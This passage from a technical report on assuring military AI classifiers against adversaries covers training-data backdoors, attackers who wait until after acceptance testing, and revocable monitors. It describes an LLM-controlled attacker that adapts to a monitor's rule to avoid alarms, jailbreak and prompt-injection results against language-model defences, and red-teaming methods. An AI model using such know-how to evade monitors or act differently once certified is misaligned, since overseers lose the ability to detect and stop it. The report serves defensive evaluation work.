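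Adding 250 poisoned documents to the training text was enough to backdoor models of every size tested, but 100 were not enough. For the largest model, 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the training text. In a separate experiment with a different backdoor, more training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

The figure of 250 doesn't transfer to image classifiers, which learn from different data in a different way. The more general lesson, that limiting the percentage of untrusted data may give little protection in a large collection, could well apply to them, but this study doesn't test that. A limit of 0.1% would still admit 1,000 untrusted pictures into a collection of a million.

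### Comparing the model with trusted copies

A buyer who knows the training data and method can also train its own models for comparison. In *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025) imagine a consumer authority that orders a model from a company without revealing that the order is a test. The authority trains 14 clean models and 14 backdoored ones, then measures how much the delivered model's answers differ from the clean models' answers. It judges that the delivered model has been tampered with if the typical difference is above a threshold set using those 28 models.

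On CIFAR-10, the method correctly classified 26 of 28 ordinarily trained models, and all 28 when the authority asked for adversarial training. A leading detector that looks for small triggers did little better than guessing on the ordinary models and no better than guessing on the adversarially trained ones, as expected, because semantic backdoors have no such trigger.

Perfect separation of 28 models does not rule out a substantial miss rate. With no misses among 14 tampered models, the zero-failure formula gives a 95% upper limit of 19% on that rate. Berta and colleagues also used the same models to choose the best of many ways to measure the difference, which probably makes the result look better than it should, although the chosen measure then worked well on several other network designs.

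This approach suits defence buyers better than most, because they can demand the data and the training method. Its main weakness is that it assumes the data are clean. If a labelling firm has poisoned the truck pictures, the buyer's supposedly clean models will contain the same backdoor and the delivered model will match them. A secret test order is also unlikely to catch a company that cheats only on the real weapon.

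### Evidence about how the model was made

The buyer needs supply chain records to find out where the training pictures came from, who labelled them and who chose the random numbers, because the model's outputs can't show this. The records need to include the source of each batch of data, the origin of the pretrained network and a list of everyone who could change the data or the network.

Access to the training data can help an auditor far more than extra output tests. If an enemy has slipped 250 tampered pictures into a training set of one million, an auditor who checks 2,995 at random has a 53% chance of drawing at least one, compared with three in a million for the same number of random output tests. Checking about 12,000 raises the chance to 95%. The auditor still has to recognise the tampering, and Reese and colleagues describe attacks in which no individual picture or label looks wrong.

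Records can also cover the training itself. A contractor can use cryptographic methods to prove that it ran an agreed program on agreed data. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) warn that the proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, which the buyer could supply. Producing such a proof takes considerably more computing than the training alone. It also does little for a buyer who hires a contractor for its expertise, because there is then no agreed program to check.

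It is hard to check a network by repeating its training and comparing the results number by number. Berta and colleagues note that parallel computing and rounding make exact repetition difficult or costly, so two honest runs can produce different networks. The buyer could instead train the final model on its own computers. This would keep the contractor away from the finished weights, but it wouldn't remove poison from the data or a backdoor from a pretrained network.

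Supply-chain records support a separate claim in the assurance argument, that only known and trusted people could have influenced a given version of the classifier. Sampling formulas cannot convert this claim into a failure rate, and a dishonest insider could still tamper with the model. The claim covers only that version, so an update with new pictures or weights needs its own records.

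## Attacks held back until after acceptance

An enemy that has found a way to fool the truck classifier has good reason not to use it while the buyer is still testing, because the buyer could then retrain the classifier or choose another weapon. If the enemy waits, the buyer accepts the classifier after 2,995 trials without a failure and first sees the trick in combat.

### Wartime reserve modes

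Armed forces have long held back some radar and radio techniques in this way. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Electronic Warfare* (2012), which sets out US doctrine, calls these wartime reserve modes. They are characteristics and operating procedures of sensors, weapons and other equipment that help in war if the opponent doesn't know or understand them, but that the opponent could exploit or neutralise if it knew about them in advance. A radar might, for instance, have pulse patterns that its crew never transmits in training, so an opponent who records the radar in peacetime would have no examples of them in its signal library. According to the doctrine, forces seldom, if ever, use such modes before a war or emergency, and opponents seldom intercept them.

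Defense News' *The US Air Force sent F-35s to defend NATO* (2023) describes a possible recent example. In early 2022, American F-35 fighters flew along NATO's eastern border to map air defences. Colonel Craig Andrle, who commanded the fighter wing, said one jet failed to identify an SA-20, a Russian surface-to-air missile system, although intelligence had already placed one there. He thought the SA-20 was "potentially" in a war reserve mode that the Americans hadn't seen before. The jet flagged the unknown object, troops updated its data, and NATO aircraft could then recognise the system. Nobody has publicly confirmed Andrle's explanation, but the episode shows that an unseen signal can prevent identification and can quickly stop working once it is detected.

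### When waiting pays

Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, treated double agents, cracked codes and new weapons as versions of one problem. Using any of them to surprise an opponent risks revealing it, so its owner has to decide whether to use it now or save it for a more important occasion.

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, modelled this choice for computer attacks. Their attacker acts only when the stakes reach some threshold. Let q be the chance that they do so in a given year, and G the average stakes when they do. Persistence P is the chance that an unused attack still works a year later, stealth S is the same chance for an attack that the owner has used, and w discounts future gains. The attack is then worth:

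value = q·G / [(1 − wP) + q·w(P − S)]

Suppose P is 80%, S is 10% and w is 0.9. If the stakes are equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6, the attacker does best to attack when they are 3 or higher. If they are equally likely to be 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32, it does best to wait for 16 or 32. Waiting makes the attack worth 16.3, compared with 11.5 if the attacker strikes every year it can.

War is much closer to the second case, and spoiling one acceptance test would usually be near the bottom of the scale. The model is about cyber conflict, so it applies here only by analogy. Netting stored in an enemy warehouse should have high persistence, but its stealth should be fairly low once weapons start missing trucks.

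Axelrod notes an exception: during a long peace, a secret capability can be worth using to influence the other side's defence investments. For example, an enemy could sabotage the test of a good weapon so that the buyer cancels the weapon.

### Singh's theorem

Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, calculated how much harm an attacker can do by waiting. The paper is about robots and software agents and doesn't discuss weapons. Certification in it means a decision that a system has passed, which for the truck classifier is acceptance. The theorem has four main premises:

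- The attacker can tell when certification happens.
- Nobody can revoke the certificate.
- Nobody inspects the system's later operation.
- While the attacker does nothing, everything the evaluator can observe has exactly the same probabilities as it would for an unattacked system.

The attacker must also remain able to cause failures after certification. The evaluator can use any test, including one that adapts to earlier results or relies on secret random choices.

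The proof uses coupling, a technique that compares two random processes by giving them the same random draws. Here the processes are tests of two copies of the truck classifier, one with no attacker and one with an attacker that does nothing until certification. Both copies see the same trucks and give the same answers, so the evaluator either certifies both at the same moment or certifies neither. After certification the attacker starts, and each use of the attacked copy fails with probability v instead of the unattacked rate p, which adds v − p expected failures per use.

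Suppose certification authorises H further uses, and the evaluator certifies an unattacked system with probability at least 1 − γ. Then:

expected extra failures ≥ H(v − p)(1 − γ)

If an attack raises a system's failure rate from 0.1% to 90%, and a clean system has a 95% chance of being certified, then attacking during 1,000 later uses causes an expected 1,000 × 0.899 × 0.95, or about 854, extra failures.

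### Why a stricter test doesn't help

The number of trials doesn't appear in the bound. A longer test affects it only by changing the chance that a clean system passes.

The truck test is already very strict. A classifier that fails exactly 0.1% of the time passes it only 5% of the time. At that pass rate, the expected excess is about 45 failures instead of 854, but only because the buyer rejects 95% of the classifiers that just meet its requirement. To pass 95% of the time, a classifier would need a true failure rate of about one in 58,000. The expected excess would then be 855 instead of 854, because the better classifier has fewer ordinary failures to subtract.

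Postponing the decision doesn't help either. It delays the attack, but the excess is the same if the buyer still authorises 1,000 uses and clean systems pass as often. The theorem doesn't show that the test's statistics are wrong, because the 95% confidence statement is about the system's behaviour during the test, which the attacker didn't change.

For one standard sequential test, Singh also proved that an attacker can do no better than to wait until certification and then attack at full strength. Interfering during the test causes failures that delay or prevent certification. This stronger result assumes that attacks are unlimited and have no lasting effects. Wartime reserve modes don't fit that assumption because each use may expose them. An enemy might therefore ration its attacks even after the weapon is in service.

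### Experiments with simulated robots and software agents

Singh's experiments tested whether such attacks are feasible in running systems. In a simulation of cooperating robots, an attacker that waited for certification made the robots plan to come too close together in 34 of the 36 episodes that followed. In another simulated scenario, it succeeded in 14 of 31 episodes. Certification in the first scenario was weak evidence of reliability, because the test was designed to exclude a failure rate of 88% and so required only three clean episodes.

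The comparison with software agents is more convincing. Singh assessed an agent 48 times on tasks in a simulated bank, and the agent earned certification every time. Singh then continued each assessment twice with the same four tasks, once with the attack and once without. The agent committed 96 security violations in 192 attacked tasks and none in the 191 completed tasks without an attack. If the one unfinished task is counted as a violation, the attack added 1.98 violations per four tasks (95% interval 1.67 to 2.29). This is good evidence that the attack caused the violations, but the 50% rate is specific to that agent and that attack.

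### Do the premises hold in war?

The first premise, that the attacker can tell when certification happens, seems safe, because an enemy can wait until the weapon is fired at its trucks. Even an unreliable signal may be enough. In another of Singh's experiments, a language model controlled the attack and saw only a signal that was right 80% of the time about whether testing was over. Its average estimate of the chance that certification had happened was 7% during the test and 74% afterwards, compared with 14% and 49% when the signal was meaningless. The useful signal also raised violations from 1.41 to 2.07 per eight tasks, but some results were missing. Under the least favourable assumptions about them, the increase shrinks to 0.28, which could be due to chance.

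It is also hard to dispute that an enemy who waits to attack leaves no trace in the test. For example, netting stored in a warehouse can't affect photographs taken on the buyer's range. The premise is weaker for a backdoor, because it is already in the network during the test and an inspector might find it.

A commander can withdraw most weapons or restrict their use, so the premise that nobody can revoke the certificate is not literally true for them. But if an army has bought 1,000 of a weapon and has no substitute, withdrawing it may give the enemy what it wanted. Revocation also comes too late for weapons already in flight.

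The F-35 episode counts against the premise that no one inspects the system in operation, since the crew noticed the problem and updated the jet. But the crew had separate intelligence about the missile system, and the jet came home with its recordings. A guided weapon destroys itself, so its owner may not learn whether it missed because of netting, jamming or an ordinary fault. NATO had similar trouble confirming its tank hits in Kosovo.

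The least realistic assumption is that the attack keeps working at the same rate for all 1,000 uses. Opponents adapt, and performance changes on both sides after fielding. If the owner found and fixed the weakness after 100 uses, the expected excess would be about 85 failures instead of 854. For a weapon, it therefore makes more sense to set H to the number of uses before the owner notices and responds than to the number bought. In the first days of a war, there could still be many uses before the owner responds.

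### Monitoring with the power to revoke

Singh also analysed what happens if the evaluator keeps monitoring the system and can stop it permanently. After each use, a monitor calculates how many times more likely the recorded failures are under a range of higher failure rates than under an agreed reference rate p₀. It revokes the certificate when this ratio reaches 1/α. If the true failure rate never exceeds p₀, the chance of a false alarm is at most α, however often the monitor checks.

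For at least eight planned uses, the number of failures above p₀ times the number of uses carried out can never exceed:

√(½H(ln(H/α) + ε)) + 1, where ε = (1 − p₀)/(4p₀)

This holds even if the attacker knows the rule and sees the current ratio. The limit grows roughly with the square root of H, while the excess without monitoring grows in proportion to H. The guarantee is loose, since the limit is about 361 failures for 1,000 uses of the truck classifier with p₀ at 0.1% and α at 5%.

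The monitor would stop a simple attack much sooner. With these settings, one failure in the first six uses triggers revocation, so an attack at full strength from the first use would normally cause only one failure. If the attack began after 500 clean uses, the monitor would stop the weapon at the sixth failure.

In a live test, Singh ran the monitor on the simulated banking agent, with a reference rate of 5%. The attacker was a language model that was given the monitor's rule and its current value. Each of the 48 deployments had 24 assigned tasks. The fixed monitor in the table tests for a single higher failure rate, 50%, instead of a range.

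| Monitoring | Deployments stopped | Violations per deployment | Tasks carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 48 | 12.00 | 24.00 |
| Range of failure rates | 45 of 48 | 3.81 | 12.21 |
| Fixed failure rate | 38 of 48 | 4.71 | 16.69 |

Neither monitor raised a false alarm in 48 deployments without an attack. Monitoring a range of rates cut violations by 68% but left almost half of the tasks undone. At the original rate of one violation per two tasks, the 12.21 tasks completed would have produced about 6.1 violations. Stopping early therefore accounts for about 5.9 of the 8.2 violations avoided. The rest were avoided because the attacker lowered the rate while the agent was running, to avoid an alarm.

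Singh favours the monitor that looks for a range of rates because an attacker can stay below the fixed monitor's threshold indefinitely and cause failures in proportion to H. In this test, though, the fixed monitor allowed about 4.5 more tasks and 0.9 more violations, with slightly fewer violations per task (28% against 31%). A buyer who badly needs the tasks done might prefer the fixed monitor.

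Monitoring is also less effective over short periods. When Singh replayed recorded attacks over only four tasks, the monitor for a range of rates prevented 0.44 of 2.00 violations per deployment. Weapons fired in salvos would present a similar problem. If a unit launches 50 weapons before anyone assesses the first result, an attack that works 90% of the time would defeat about 45 of them, whatever the monitor does afterwards.

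The monitor needs trustworthy reports of every outcome, and such reports are scarce in combat. Permanent revocation also gives the enemy a reason to cause early failures. With the truck classifier's settings, one failure in the first six uses takes all the remaining weapons out of service, including those that would have worked.

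## Red-team results and measures of attacker effort

An enemy can keep a trick out of the acceptance test, but the buyer can hire a red team to try to find it first. For the truck classifier, the buyer might give ten engineers netting, paint and perhaps a copy of the software, and ask them to make the classifier fail.

The red team reports which attacks worked, under what conditions, and which failed. The successes are much stronger evidence than the failures.

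### What success and failure prove

Suppose the team picks 100 trucks at random and finds an allowed change that fools the classifier on 30 of them. The adversarial error rate is then at least 22%, with 95% confidence. The failed attacks on the other 70 trucks don't put an upper limit on the rate, because it covers every allowed change, including ones that only a cleverer enemy would find.

A red team's success still depends on the access the team had. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), a call for proposals from the US Defense Department's research agency, warns that most published attacks assume direct control of the model's inputs and full knowledge of its weights. Their success rates may therefore exaggerate the danger in the field. If the red team needed the truck classifier's weights, the buyer has to judge whether an enemy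 could steal them or build a good enough substitute model.

How much a failed exercise should reassure the buyer depends on how good the team is at finding weaknesses. Suppose the buyer starts out 90% sure that the classifier has a weakness the enemy could exploit, and the team would find such a weakness 70% of the time. If the team finds nothing, the probability that there is a weakness becomes:

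(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1) = 73%

With a team that finds only 20% of weaknesses, the figure would still be 88%. The buyer could estimate a team's skill by planting known weaknesses in copies of the classifier and counting how many the team finds, although real weaknesses may be harder to find.

### Twenty failed attempts

If a team makes 20 independent attempts and none succeeds, the zero-failure formula gives a 95% upper bound on its success rate:

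1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 13.9%

Twenty failed attempts in a row are weak evidence even about a red team's own success rate. A team with a true success rate of 3% per attempt would fail 20 times in a row 54% of the time. An enemy with the same rate who made 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

The attempts may not be independent either. If the team tried four netting patterns at five distances each, the 20 attempts may provide little more information than four independent ones, and four failed attempts support a bound of only 53%.

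The 13.9% figure also applies only to this team, with its methods and access. An enemy may have a captured weapon, hundreds of specialists and a year to work. More attempts by the same team would give a better estimate of its own success rate, but wouldn't show how much higher the enemy's would be. It makes more sense to give the team at least as much access as the enemy could plausibly get, and to bring in people who think differently from one another.

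### Measuring effort instead of attempts

Counting attempts gives a five-minute idea the same weight as a six-month project. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (1993), Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues proposed measuring an attacker's effort instead. At the time, the US government graded computer systems largely by the safeguards in their design. Littlewood and colleagues objected that a system with a higher grade wasn't necessarily harder to break into. They wanted a measure of how systems behave in use, like the mean time to failure in reliability engineering.

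Time alone is not an adequate measure of security, because a system that nobody attacks can run for years without a breach. A measure of attacker effort can include money, working hours, experience and ability. It also covers attacks in which time matters very little. A bribe takes a moment, and its chance of success depends on its size. An insider who plants a backdoor does nearly all the work before the system is in use.

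Let E be the effort an attacker needs for a first success. Littlewood and colleagues describe a system's security by the probability that it withstands an effort of e:

R(e) = P(E > e)

The probability that a weapon gets through a whole war also depends on how much effort the enemy puts in. This is separate from how well the weapon resists a given amount of effort, which is a property of the weapon that a buyer can test. The enemy's effort is a property of the weapon's environment, and the buyer has to estimate it from intelligence or guesswork.

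Red teams can record effort as time, queries, money or access. The number of queries matters most when the defender can limit or detect them. One automated attack on language models makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in total, which an online service might detect. An enemy that had captured a truck classifier could query it offline as often as it liked.

Measuring effort in money lets the buyer compare the cost of an attack with what the enemy gains from it. Access is harder to put on the same scale because there is no way to convert hours with the model's weights into hours without them, so it seems better to report a separate result for each level of access. Skill also affects the time needed. McQueen, Boyer and colleagues (2005) calculate an expected time to break into a computer component from its known weaknesses and the attacker's skill level in *Time-to-Compromise Model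 for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation*.

### 400 hours without a success

Suppose ten people attack the truck classifier for 40 hours each, making 400 team-hours, and never succeed. If the success rate is a constant λ per hour, the chance of no success in 400 hours is e^(−400λ). Setting this to 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound on λ of about 0.0075 per hour. The mean time to a first success is 1/λ, so its 95% lower bound is:

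400 / ln(20) ≈ 134 hours

An attacker who takes 134 hours on average to succeed will often succeed much sooner. The chance of success is 26% within the first 40 hours and almost 100% within 2,000 hours. At an assumed $200 an hour, 134 hours of work costs about $27,000, which may be less than the price of one guided weapon.

To show with 95% confidence that an enemy with 2,000 hours has at most a 5% chance of success, the red team would have to work for about 117,000 hours without succeeding. That is about 58 times the enemy's effort, even if the enemy is no more skilled than the red team.

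### When the success rate changes

The calculation also assumes that every hour of work is equally likely to bring success. Littlewood and colleagues gave reasons to expect otherwise. Attackers probably try their most promising ideas first, so their success rate falls over time, but they also learn about the system from failed attempts, which raises it.

A standard formula from reliability engineering shows how much this matters:

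chance of no success after e hours = exp(−(e/s)ᵏ)

Here s sets the scale in hours, and k determines how the success rate changes. The rate falls if k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1, and rises if k is above 1. The table gives the lower bound on the mean after 400 hours without success. The last two columns show the chances for an attacker whose mean equals that bound.

| Success rate over time | Lower bound on mean time | Chance of success in first 10 hours | Chance in next 100 hours after 400 failed hours |
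|---|---|---|---|
| Falling (k = 0.5) | 89 hours | 38% | 30% |
| Constant (k = 1) | 134 hours | 7% | 53% |
| Rising (k = 2) | 205 hours | 0.2% | 81% |

If the rate falls, 134 hours is too optimistic, and quick successes are much more likely than the constant-rate calculation suggests. If the rate rises, the bound on the mean is higher, but the team may have stopped just before it would have succeeded. Nobody can tell from the 400 hours which row is right, because a team that never succeeds gives no information about when successes tend to come.

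Experiments in the 1990s gave some support to a constant rate of breaches, but only for part of an attack. *Security intrusion process* (1997) describes an experiment in which undergraduate students attacked a distributed computer system. *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1997) uses such experiments to divide attacks into three phases. Attackers rarely succeed while learning about the system, succeed much more often once they apply standard methods, and then rarely succeed when those methods run out and they have to invent new ones. The times between breaches in the second phase fitted a constant rate.

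The phases suggest a problem for short exercises, although students breaking into computers in the 1990s are a poor model for a state attacking a weapon. A team that spends most of its 400 hours learning how the classifier works may report no successes just before it knows enough to defeat the classifier. In later data on cyber intrusions, other distributions also fitted better than a constant rate, and the time to compromise a system fell with each successful intrusion.

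Reuse reduces the effort per attack even more. Suppose the enemy needs 400 hours to find a netting pattern that works, then one hour to make each further net. Over 1,000 trucks, the average is about 1.4 hours per truck. Littlewood and colleagues expected breaches to come in clusters for this reason. They also pointed out that failed attempts are worth something, since an attacker who has ruled out most possible passwords could sell that knowledge. A red team should therefore report both how long an attack took to find and how long it takes to repeat.

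Attack software makes effort harder to measure in hours. One person running 100 copies of an attack program gets 2,400 program-hours in a day, which could be worth far more or far less than 2,400 hours of expert work. Talluri describes a 2025 benchmark in which AI agents tried to break defences on their own. One agent succeeded on 75% of simplified exercises but only 13% of real implementations, while an agent using a stronger model succeeded on 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real implementations. These rates are probably out of date, because models have improved a lot since then. A bound from last year's red team can become too optimistic when a better model comes out, even if the classifier stays the same.

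### Defences that had faced only weak attacks

Researchers have often called a defence robust because their own attacks on it were weak. Talluri describes how one research group broke seven defences from one machine-learning conference in 2018. A common problem is gradient masking, in which the defence disrupts the calculation an attacker uses to work out which way to change each pixel. The attack fails, but the inputs that fool the model still exist, and a better attack can find them.

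AutoAttack exposed many inflated claims when researchers retested more than 50 defences, but it can miss failures. Another attack in Talluri's review outperformed it on 16 of 20 defended models.

Language models provide a recent example. Their developers try to prevent jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to produce forbidden content, and prompt injections, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, often after testing them against fixed lists of old attacks or generic searches with little computing power.

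Nasr and colleagues tested defences with adaptive attacks, which change in response to the defence. They used several kinds of automated search and ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. Most of the defences failed against more than 90% of the adaptive attacks. For example, 2% of a fixed set of attacks had succeeded against one model trained to resist prompt injection, compared with 96% of adaptive attacks. The most resistant of four filters meant to detect malicious inputs let through 71% of adaptive attacks.

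Some of these defences relied on attackers not knowing how they worked. The team's search beat one of them 76% of the time without that knowledge and 95% of the time with it. Secrecy therefore helped, but a buyer would have been badly wrong to treat it as the defence's main protection.

On a selected subset of the tests, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together succeeded every time. The comparison favours the humans because it pools many people's efforts, but it does show that a buyer who had used only automated search would have missed weaknesses that people could find. For image classifiers, though, simple programs have usually found failures that no person would. A red team for the truck classifier probably needs both people and automated search, because the enemy can use a computer to design a pattern and a resourceful crew to hide a truck.

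The warning about test methods applies to weapons too, but the 90% figure doesn't, because language models take text and the truck classifier takes pictures. In each case, the fixed attacks were a sample from the past, and success against them showed very little about how a defense would perform against an attacker who adapts. NIST also argues that security evaluations have to keep changing because real attackers do, and sees human red-team competitions as a way to achieve this.

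Nasr and colleagues assumed ample computing power and tested whether a defence could be broken, without measuring how hard it was. They argue that a defence offers no real security if a cluster of processors can break it in 24 hours. This seems right for a weapon's software, since any state that can fight a modern war can afford the computing time. The objection that such studies give the attacker too much has more force when an attack needs physical trials, captured hardware or a quick response in combat. For those attacks, a buyer needs to know the hours and costs as well as the success rate.

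### Faulty attack tools

A red team can also fail because its software doesn't work properly. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) describe AttackBench, a system for comparing programs that attack image classifiers. They ran 102 attacks, each with the same query limit, against nine networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

For each network, AttackBench records how much accuracy remains as the allowed changes grow. It combines the most damaging results from all the attacks into a single curve, then scores each attack by how close it comes to that curve. An attack that matches the curve everywhere scores 100%.

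One well-known attack scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another. Both libraries used the same name for the attack, but their versions differed in details such as the number of restarts. A buyer whose red team used the weaker version could easily have accepted a fragile classifier as robust.

A score of 100% on AttackBench means only that an attack did as well as the best of those tested. An attack that nobody has invented yet could do better, so AttackBench can identify a weak attack but can't show that a strong one finds every failure.

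To catch the worst cases, the team can first run its tools on an ordinary network with no defences, where a competent attack should bring accuracy close to zero. If it doesn't, the team's failure against the defended classifier is not evidence that the defence works. Teams should also check their successes, because an attack can cause the software that scores it to record a success when it has failed. Nasr and colleagues examined all of their successes by hand for this reason.

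### DARPA's SABER programme

Most of this evidence comes from laboratories. DARPA designed SABER to find out what similar attacks can do to military vehicles and drones in realistic conditions. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, the programme's manager, Bastian (2025), states the programme's hypothesis that a red team with the latest tools and methods for combining attacks should assess battlefield AI more effectively than a team without them.

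The programme combines physical changes to the surroundings, inputs designed to fool AI, cyberattacks and electronic warfare. Bastian says no earlier work had combined all four. A team might, for example, steal a model through a computer network and use it to design a better physical pattern. Earlier studies mostly tested such steps separately, so they don't show how often a whole chain would succeed. If a chain has four independent steps that each work 70% of the time, the whole chain works 24% of the time, though an enemy with several possible chains could succeed more often.

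SABER's plan covers 24 months. After four months of preparation, the red team spends nine months attacking a self-driving ground vehicle to try to lower its average speed. It then spends nine months attacking drones, trying to make their missions fail. The last two months are for writing up the methods. Each nine-month exercise has four experiments of about a week, in months one, three, six and nine. The first uses only existing tools and provides a baseline.

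The call for proposals says that the red team will start without passwords, model weights or backdoors already in place. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that the exercises will try different levels of access, from full knowledge of the model to less than ordinary black-box access, and will examine how hard the attacks are to detect. Testing several levels of access is much better than running a single exercise with one level, because it could show how much each kind of secrecy hinders attackers.

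DARPA scores the red team with a formula that includes effort:

effectiveness = 1 / (θ_P·P + θ_T·T + θ_C·C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without attack. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, scaled between 0 and 1. The θ values are weights that add up to 1. The targets for the three later experiments are improvements of 10%, 20% and 40% over the baseline.

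The formula sensibly rewards cheap and fast attacks, but the score alone may not show what has improved. Suppose P has a weight of 0.5, and T and C have weights of 0.25 each. If the vehicle keeps 60% of its speed under attack, and T and C are both 0.8, the score is 1.43. If the team then halves the time and cost without slowing the vehicle any further, the score rises to 2.0, which meets the 40% target. A buyer would learn more from seeing the three numbers separately.

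The plan also makes the hypothesis hard to test. By month nine the red team will have both better tools and nine months of experience with the same vehicle, and either could explain an improvement over the first experiment. A fairer test would have a second team work for the same nine months with only the old tools.

The contracts are fairly small by military standards. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* reports contracts of $4.7 million for Lockheed Martin and $3.9 million for BAE Systems. In May 2026, the software company Kitware announced a two-year, $4 million contract that includes taking part in field tests (Kitware, 2026).

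No results from SABER's exercises appear to be public as of early December 2026, so SABER has provided a test design but no success rates. Outsiders may never see detailed results, because attendees need a security clearance and DARPA has to approve any publication. Secrecy is understandable for attacks that might work on American weapons, but it prevents outsiders from checking how skilled the red team was or how hard it tried.

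### Comparison with cyber testing

The US military already has a routine for this kind of test in ordinary cyber security. Bastian lists six phases, which start with understanding the security requirements and the ways an attacker could get in. In a later phase, the cooperative assessment, testers look for weaknesses with the help of the system's staff. In the last phase, the adversarial assessment, a red team plays the enemy and attacks the system in realistic use.

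In March 2025, Bastian found only early versions of the first three phases for AI, and nothing equivalent to the adversarial phases. The department had no proper guidelines for certifying AI red teams, no test ground for attacks that mix physical, digital and cyber methods, and no adequate tools or established procedures. SABER is meant to fill these gaps. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* lists the Pentagon's operational test office among SABER's partners, which should make it easier for formal testing to adopt the results.

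Cyber assessments are a good model in two ways. They test a whole system instead of an isolated program, and they run the cooperative phase first, so the red team doesn't waste its limited time on weaknesses that the staff could have pointed out. But an adversarial assessment that finds no weaknesses has the same limits as the 400 hours of failed attacks on the truck classifier, because it covers only one team with a given level of access for a given time.

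Repairs to AI systems are harder to trust than repairs to ordinary software. When a cyber red team gets in through a faulty piece of code, programmers can often fix that code and check that the attack no longer works. If a red team fools the truck classifier with a netting pattern, the maker can retrain the classifier on that pattern, but a slightly different pattern may still fool it. Nasr and colleagues found that training on known attacks gave little protection against new ones. They make an exception for adversarial training, but only against the kinds of attack it searches for. After each repair, the red team therefore needs time to repeat the old attack and look for new ones.

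The two kinds of assessment also cover different attacks. SABER's rules allow a cyberattack that changes what the vehicle's AI perceives, but not one that takes over the steering directly. This restriction keeps the research focused on AI, but an enemy will use whichever route is easier. A buyer who wants to know how much effort it takes to stop the whole vehicle should let one red team choose either route.

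## Mathematical guarantees against bounded attacks

A certified bound rules out every successful attack within a stated limit, including attacks nobody has thought of, whereas a red team that fails to fool the truck classifier has ruled out only the attacks it tried. The two main ways to get such a bound are formal verification, which proves that a network gives the same answer over a whole region of inputs, and randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an input and takes the classifier's majority answer. Both usually cover only changes much smaller than repainting a truck would make.

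### Formal verification

The tester first defines a region, for example all images that differ from one truck photograph by at most 2 brightness steps out of 255 at each pixel. A program called a verifier must then prove that the network classifies every image in the region as "military", or find one that it doesn't. A grey image with 10,000 pixels has up to 5¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ variants in this region, so the verifier can't try them all.

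The verifier starts with the lowest and highest allowed values for each pixel. It uses them to calculate a range for every number in the network's first layer, then in the next, until it has a range for each label's score. If the lowest possible score for "military" is above the highest possible score for "civilian", no image within the allowed pixel values can change the label.

The calculated ranges are often too wide. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. One layer calculates x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, which both lie between −2 and 2, and the next layer adds the two results. The sum is 2x₁, so it lies between −2 and 2. A method that tracks only ranges gets −4 to 4, because it ignores that both results depend on the same inputs.

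In a deep network, these errors build up until the verifier can't prove things that are true. Better methods track how each number depends on the original inputs. If that isn't enough, the verifier can split the region into smaller pieces and check each one. With unlimited time this gives a definite answer, but in the worst case the time needed grows exponentially with the size of the network.

Designers can also build a network that is easy to check. If a change of length d to the image can alter the margin between the two labels' scores by at most K·d, a margin of m guarantees the label out to a distance of m/K. In an ordinary network, K is too large for this guarantee to be useful. For example, ten layers that can each double a change give a K of 1,024. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) keeps K at 1 by using layers that never enlarge a change, and scales the design to networks with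 one to two billion parameters.

Verifiers are software and can give wrong results. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists eight of 13 tools with at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample, including the winner, which had one. Rounding is a subtler problem, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic whereas a weapon's processor rounds numbers. A label that is only just provable might therefore change on the real hardware. The competition's organisers eventually want tools to produce proofs, which would let a buyer check a result without trusting the verifier.

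### Randomized smoothing

Smoothing suits large networks because the defender only needs to run the network and never has to analyse its inner workings. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the guarantee that later work builds on. For one truck photograph, the procedure is:

1. Choose a noise level σ and make copies of the photograph, adding independent bell-curve noise of size σ to every pixel.
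2. Run the classifier on a small batch, say 100 copies, and take the most common label as the candidate.
3. Run it on a much larger batch of fresh copies and count how many get the candidate label.
4. From that count, calculate p, a lower bound on the candidate's true share, with 99.9% confidence.
5. If p is above one half, certify the label out to the radius R. Otherwise, issue no certificate.

The radius is:

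R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse bell-curve function from the isoperimetric result. The majority label stays the same under any change to the photograph shorter than R, where length is measured as in that result and brightness runs from 0 to 1.

The radius is largest when all n copies agree. The lower bound is then p = α^(1/n), which is the acceptance test's zero-failure formula rearranged, with α = 0.001 for 99.9% confidence. Even then, the radius grows slowly with n. It is about 3.2σ for 10,000 copies (p = 0.99931), about 3.8σ for 100,000 (p = 0.999931) and about 4.3σ for a million. If 100 of 10,000 copies get a different label, the radius drops from about 3.2σ to about 2.2σ.

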